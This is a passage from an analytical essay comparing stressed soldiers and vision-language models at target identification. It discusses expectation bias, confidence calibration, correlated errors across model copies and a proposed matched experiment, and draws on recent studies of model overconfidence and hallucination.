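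The comparison is limited because people chose from a list of answers, while the models had to produce a number. Also, only 16 to 28 people saw the pictures at each speed, and most were young graduates. GPT-5 scored 31% on the whole benchmark, better than the earlier models, but got only 5% of the altered animals right.

Some tasks are hard for both people and models. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), models tended to be less accurate on the geometric concepts that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73). The paper explains this by arguing that people work through hard problems step by step, which the models do badly. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) found that frontier models broadly resemble people in classic search tasks but differ when the target is absent and when they have to count. It predicts that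 people would perform more like the models if they had too little time to search, but it did not test this. The leg-counting results only partly fit that prediction, because even at 0.2 seconds people did far better than the models.

### Whether expectation shifts bias or sensitivity

In the shooting games, expectation mostly shifted the players' threshold, while in the Boston experiment, framing the bombing negatively lowered sensitivity. A comparable test of a model would have to use the same pictures under different expectations, and a study of illusory faces comes close to doing this.

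People often see a face in an electrical outlet or a piece of wood while knowing that nobody is there. The dataset in *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) contains about 5,000 photographs of such objects, and its annotators judged what kind of being each face resembled. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) had six vision models classify the faces as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They also gave the models versions of 400 faces that people had read as non-human, with the pieces shuffled so that no face remained. The table shows how LLaVA-1.5's answers changed depending on how the categories were described.

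| Description of the categories | Faces called human | Shuffled faces called human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11% | 6% | 0.3 | +1.4 |
| Names with definitions, such as "a human face" | 59% | 25% | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Definitions, plus a hint that there may be a face-like pattern | 96% | 100% | −1.3 | −2.4 |

Neither kind of picture shows a person, so d' here measures how much the answer "human" depends on the arrangement of the face rather than accuracy. The last row is approximate because its 100% figure needs a correction. Even so, the wording changed both measures. With the hint, LLaVA was far more likely to answer "human", and it gave that answer more often for shuffled pieces than for faces.

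Moving the threshold would not fix a model whose bias and sensitivity both change with the wording of an operator's request. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, though, and current models may be much more consistent.

People are not always more accurate than models. A standard face detector found a face in only about 1% of a set of objects that all look like faces to people. Human viewers avoid a false report because they also recognise the object itself, such as an outlet.

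### Whether confidence warns of an error

Arkin's cautious robot would hold fire when its certainty was low, which helps only if its certainty falls when it is likely to be wrong. A calibration table partly checks this by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 20 points |
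| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 17 percentage points

This model is overconfident, but its confidence is slightly informative, with an AUROC of 0.60 if ties count as half. A second model that gave every answer 68% confidence and got 68% of them right would have an ECE of zero, yet its scores would not help users tell which answers were wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses psychologists' terms for these properties, metacognitive calibration for how well confidence matches accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity for how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration leads users to misread a score, but the score can still help them find errors if it has some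 sensitivity.

VLMs are often much more confident than they are accurate. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 how sure they were of their answers about altered pictures, the models' average stated confidence was 91%, but only 18% of the answers were correct. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured confidence from token probabilities instead, and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 ordinary questions about photographs. The model's average confidence was 99.9% and its accuracy was 55.6%, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 44 points. Every answer would have passed a 90% confidence threshold.

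Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small models multiple-choice questions about food photographs that he had degraded in six ways. On the darkest images, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but its stated confidence was still 87%. At that confidence, a drone programmed to act only above 80% would still have acted.

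Ferdous concludes that the model's token probabilities help identify errors that its stated confidence does not. This is plausible but less certain than his title suggests. With about 100 questions per condition, 99% accuracy on clean images means one error, so the AUROC there depends entirely on that answer. Strong glare is a better test because it caused about 13 errors. Under glare, the AUROC was 0.91 for token probabilities and 0.69 for stated confidence. In the darkest images, where a warning mattered most, it was only 0.62 for token probabilities and 0.68 for stated confidence. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving the model the picture.

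Training can greatly improve calibration. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced the expected calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 42 points to 10 across thirteen benchmarks. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the same kind of training did not tie confidence more closely to the model's account of the image and its reasoning, and that the link to vision was the weakest. A model could therefore learn how often it is right on a type of question without learning to notice that it has misread a particular picture. The way confidence is measured also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and token probabilities do not measure the same thing, and that models are mostly overconfident when they put their confidence into words.

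The closest human evidence comes from the students tested by Payne and colleagues. They reported low confidence in the mistakes they made when rushed, which was a much better warning of error than the models' stated confidence in these studies. But the students were judging clear, familiar objects. No comparable ratings seem to exist for soldiers looking at blurred or dark images, and the Vincennes and Kabul cases suggest that people can be confidently wrong in those conditions too.

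### Whether a second look corrects it

The students in Payne and colleagues' study corrected most of their rushed errors when they could answer again without a deadline. The models Vo and colleagues tested gained far less from a second chance. Asking them to double-check raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and telling them to rely only on the image raised it by 1.9. On the animal images, telling them to locate each leg before counting added less than a point.

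Even showing the five models the ordinary and altered animals side by side didn't help. They correctly said the two had different numbers of legs only 12% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Closer inspection may help a model more than asking it the same question again. When o4-mini used its cropping and zooming tools, it answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% overall. It may have used the tools on easier questions, and it still got only 8% of the animals right when it used them. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10% to 61% when the prompt included labelled examples and a hint that the number of legs was unusual. An operator could give such a hint only if they already suspected the answer, and the hint might cause errors on ordinary animals, which this experiment did not test.

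People do not always correct themselves either. A second look probably does not help much when the view is poor or when, as in Kabul, they interpret each new detail in light of the same belief.

### Whether every copy makes the same mistake

Many drones may run the same model, whereas soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and fears. Results from Vo and colleagues, who ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on every question, suggest how similar the errors of such copies could be. On average, a model's most common answer to a question made up 93% of its five answers. The models got 18% of answers right, and at least one of the five was right for 27% of questions. If each run had independently had an 18% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 63%. Part of the difference arises because some questions are harder than others, which would affect people too.

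Different models also made the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which come from different companies, both gave the normal number of legs for every altered animal. Using one to check the other would not have caught any of these errors.

Shared errors do not change the average number of mistakes, but they make large clusters more likely. If N observers each have a probability p of error, and ρ is the correlation between any two observers' errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

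√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

If 100 observers each have a 5% error rate, they make five errors on average, however correlated their errors are. The standard deviation is about 2 if the errors are independent, 15 if their correlation is 0.5, and 22 if the observers are copies of one model that always err together. In the last case, all 100 are right 95% of the time and all 100 are wrong the other 5%, so a commander would gain nothing by waiting for several drones to agree.

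The errors of real copies of a model would differ somewhat, because the copies would see the scene from different angles and might receive different prompts. Human errors are not fully independent either. In Correll and colleagues' study, one picture misled nearly all the players, and soldiers who hear the same briefing may share the same false expectation. How strongly soldiers' errors correlate in the field is unknown. One advantage of shared model errors is that an engineer who finds one can correct every copy with a single update.

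### The same answer for different reasons

A person and a model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and so can two models. In the study of illusory faces, with the categories defined, LLaVA-1.5 called 59% of the non-human faces human and Qwen2-VL-2B called 51% human. Chen and colleagues then replaced each face with a plain patch of its average colour. LLaVA never called a patch human, but Qwen did so every time. When asked simply to describe 20 of the patches, Qwen described a person in each, such as one standing in a room with a white wall. LLaVA's answers therefore depended at least partly on the face, whereas Qwen answered "human" even without one. In target identification, LLaVA's error would resemble misclassification, while Qwen's is a very pure form of object hallucination.

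Newer models show a similar mixture with optical illusions. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) found that the leading models of that year often reported illusions in lookalike images that contained none. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 300 new drawings based on 25 classic illusions. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was actually longer, but usually gave it when asked which line looked longer, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. People's illusions similarly persist after they learn that the lines are equal.

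To find out why, Watanabe reversed or removed the parts of each drawing that cause the illusion. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet's answers changed to match the altered drawing for 16 of the 25 illusions. For at least four others, including a triangle that people see between notched discs, it gave the illusory answer even when the cause of the illusion was missing, apparently because it recognised the famous figure. Watanabe accepts that the answers for the 16 could also reflect learned descriptions of how such figures look to people. He did not test people, so the study compares models with published accounts of human vision.

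The leg-counting errors partly resemble what Payne and colleagues call executive failure, since the vision encoders seemed to register the right number. Similarly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to all five rings of an altered Audi logo but answered "four". However, the models usually repeated their errors when they had another chance, so the human category does not fit them very well.

To compare the risks, a commander mainly needs to know how often a person and a model each make mistakes, and with what consequences. Choosing a remedy also requires knowing the cause. For example, a short delay helps a person who pressed the wrong key, but it would not help a model that gives the same answer every time.

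### An experiment with soldiers and models

No published study seems to have tested soldiers under stress and VLMs on the same scenes. The leg-counting study comes closest, but its participants were civilians looking at animals, and the only stress was time pressure. Comparing a model's benchmark score with a soldier's error rate from a shooting game would mix up differences between the observers with differences in the pictures, the proportion of targets and the scoring.

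A matched experiment would show soldiers and models the same clear, dark and blurred images of people holding rifles, tools or nothing. Each observer would answer "armed", "unarmed" or "cannot tell" and give a confidence score, with the same penalties for false alarms, misses and abstentions. The soldiers' briefing would match the models' prompt. Some observers in each group would receive a neutral request, and others an order to locate the armed men.

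Soldiers would do the task when rested and calm, and again when short of sleep or facing return fire with soap cartridges. The rested condition is needed to tell how much of a difference was due to stress. Soldiers and models would have the same deadlines, and any time a model spends reasoning or zooming in would count toward them. Another round without a deadline would measure how many errors each corrects.

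The share of armed people would also have to be the same. One round could use 50%, as in the shooting games, and another 1%. At 1%, each soldier would see three armed people in 300 scenes, so 50 soldiers would make only 150 judgements of armed people. They would make 14,850 judgements of unarmed people, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well. If many soldiers and several copies of each model saw each scene, the experiment could also measure how often their errors coincide. The confidence scores would allow a fuller analysis of sensitivity and bias. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports one on text, without assuming that the evidence varies as much for targets as for non-targets.

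A third group of soldiers should work with the model's answers in front of them, because that is how armed forces are likely to use it. Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue in Opinio Juris that tests should cover the whole system, including the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model could outperform tired soldiers when each works alone and still make them less accurate if they accept its false alarms.

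If a model told armed from unarmed people better than stressed soldiers did, without abstaining more often, the result would support Arkin's prediction for that kind of scene. It would not settle Amodei's point about judgement, because the experiment tests only identification, and a soldier who correctly sees a rifle still has to decide whether the man holding it is surrendering.
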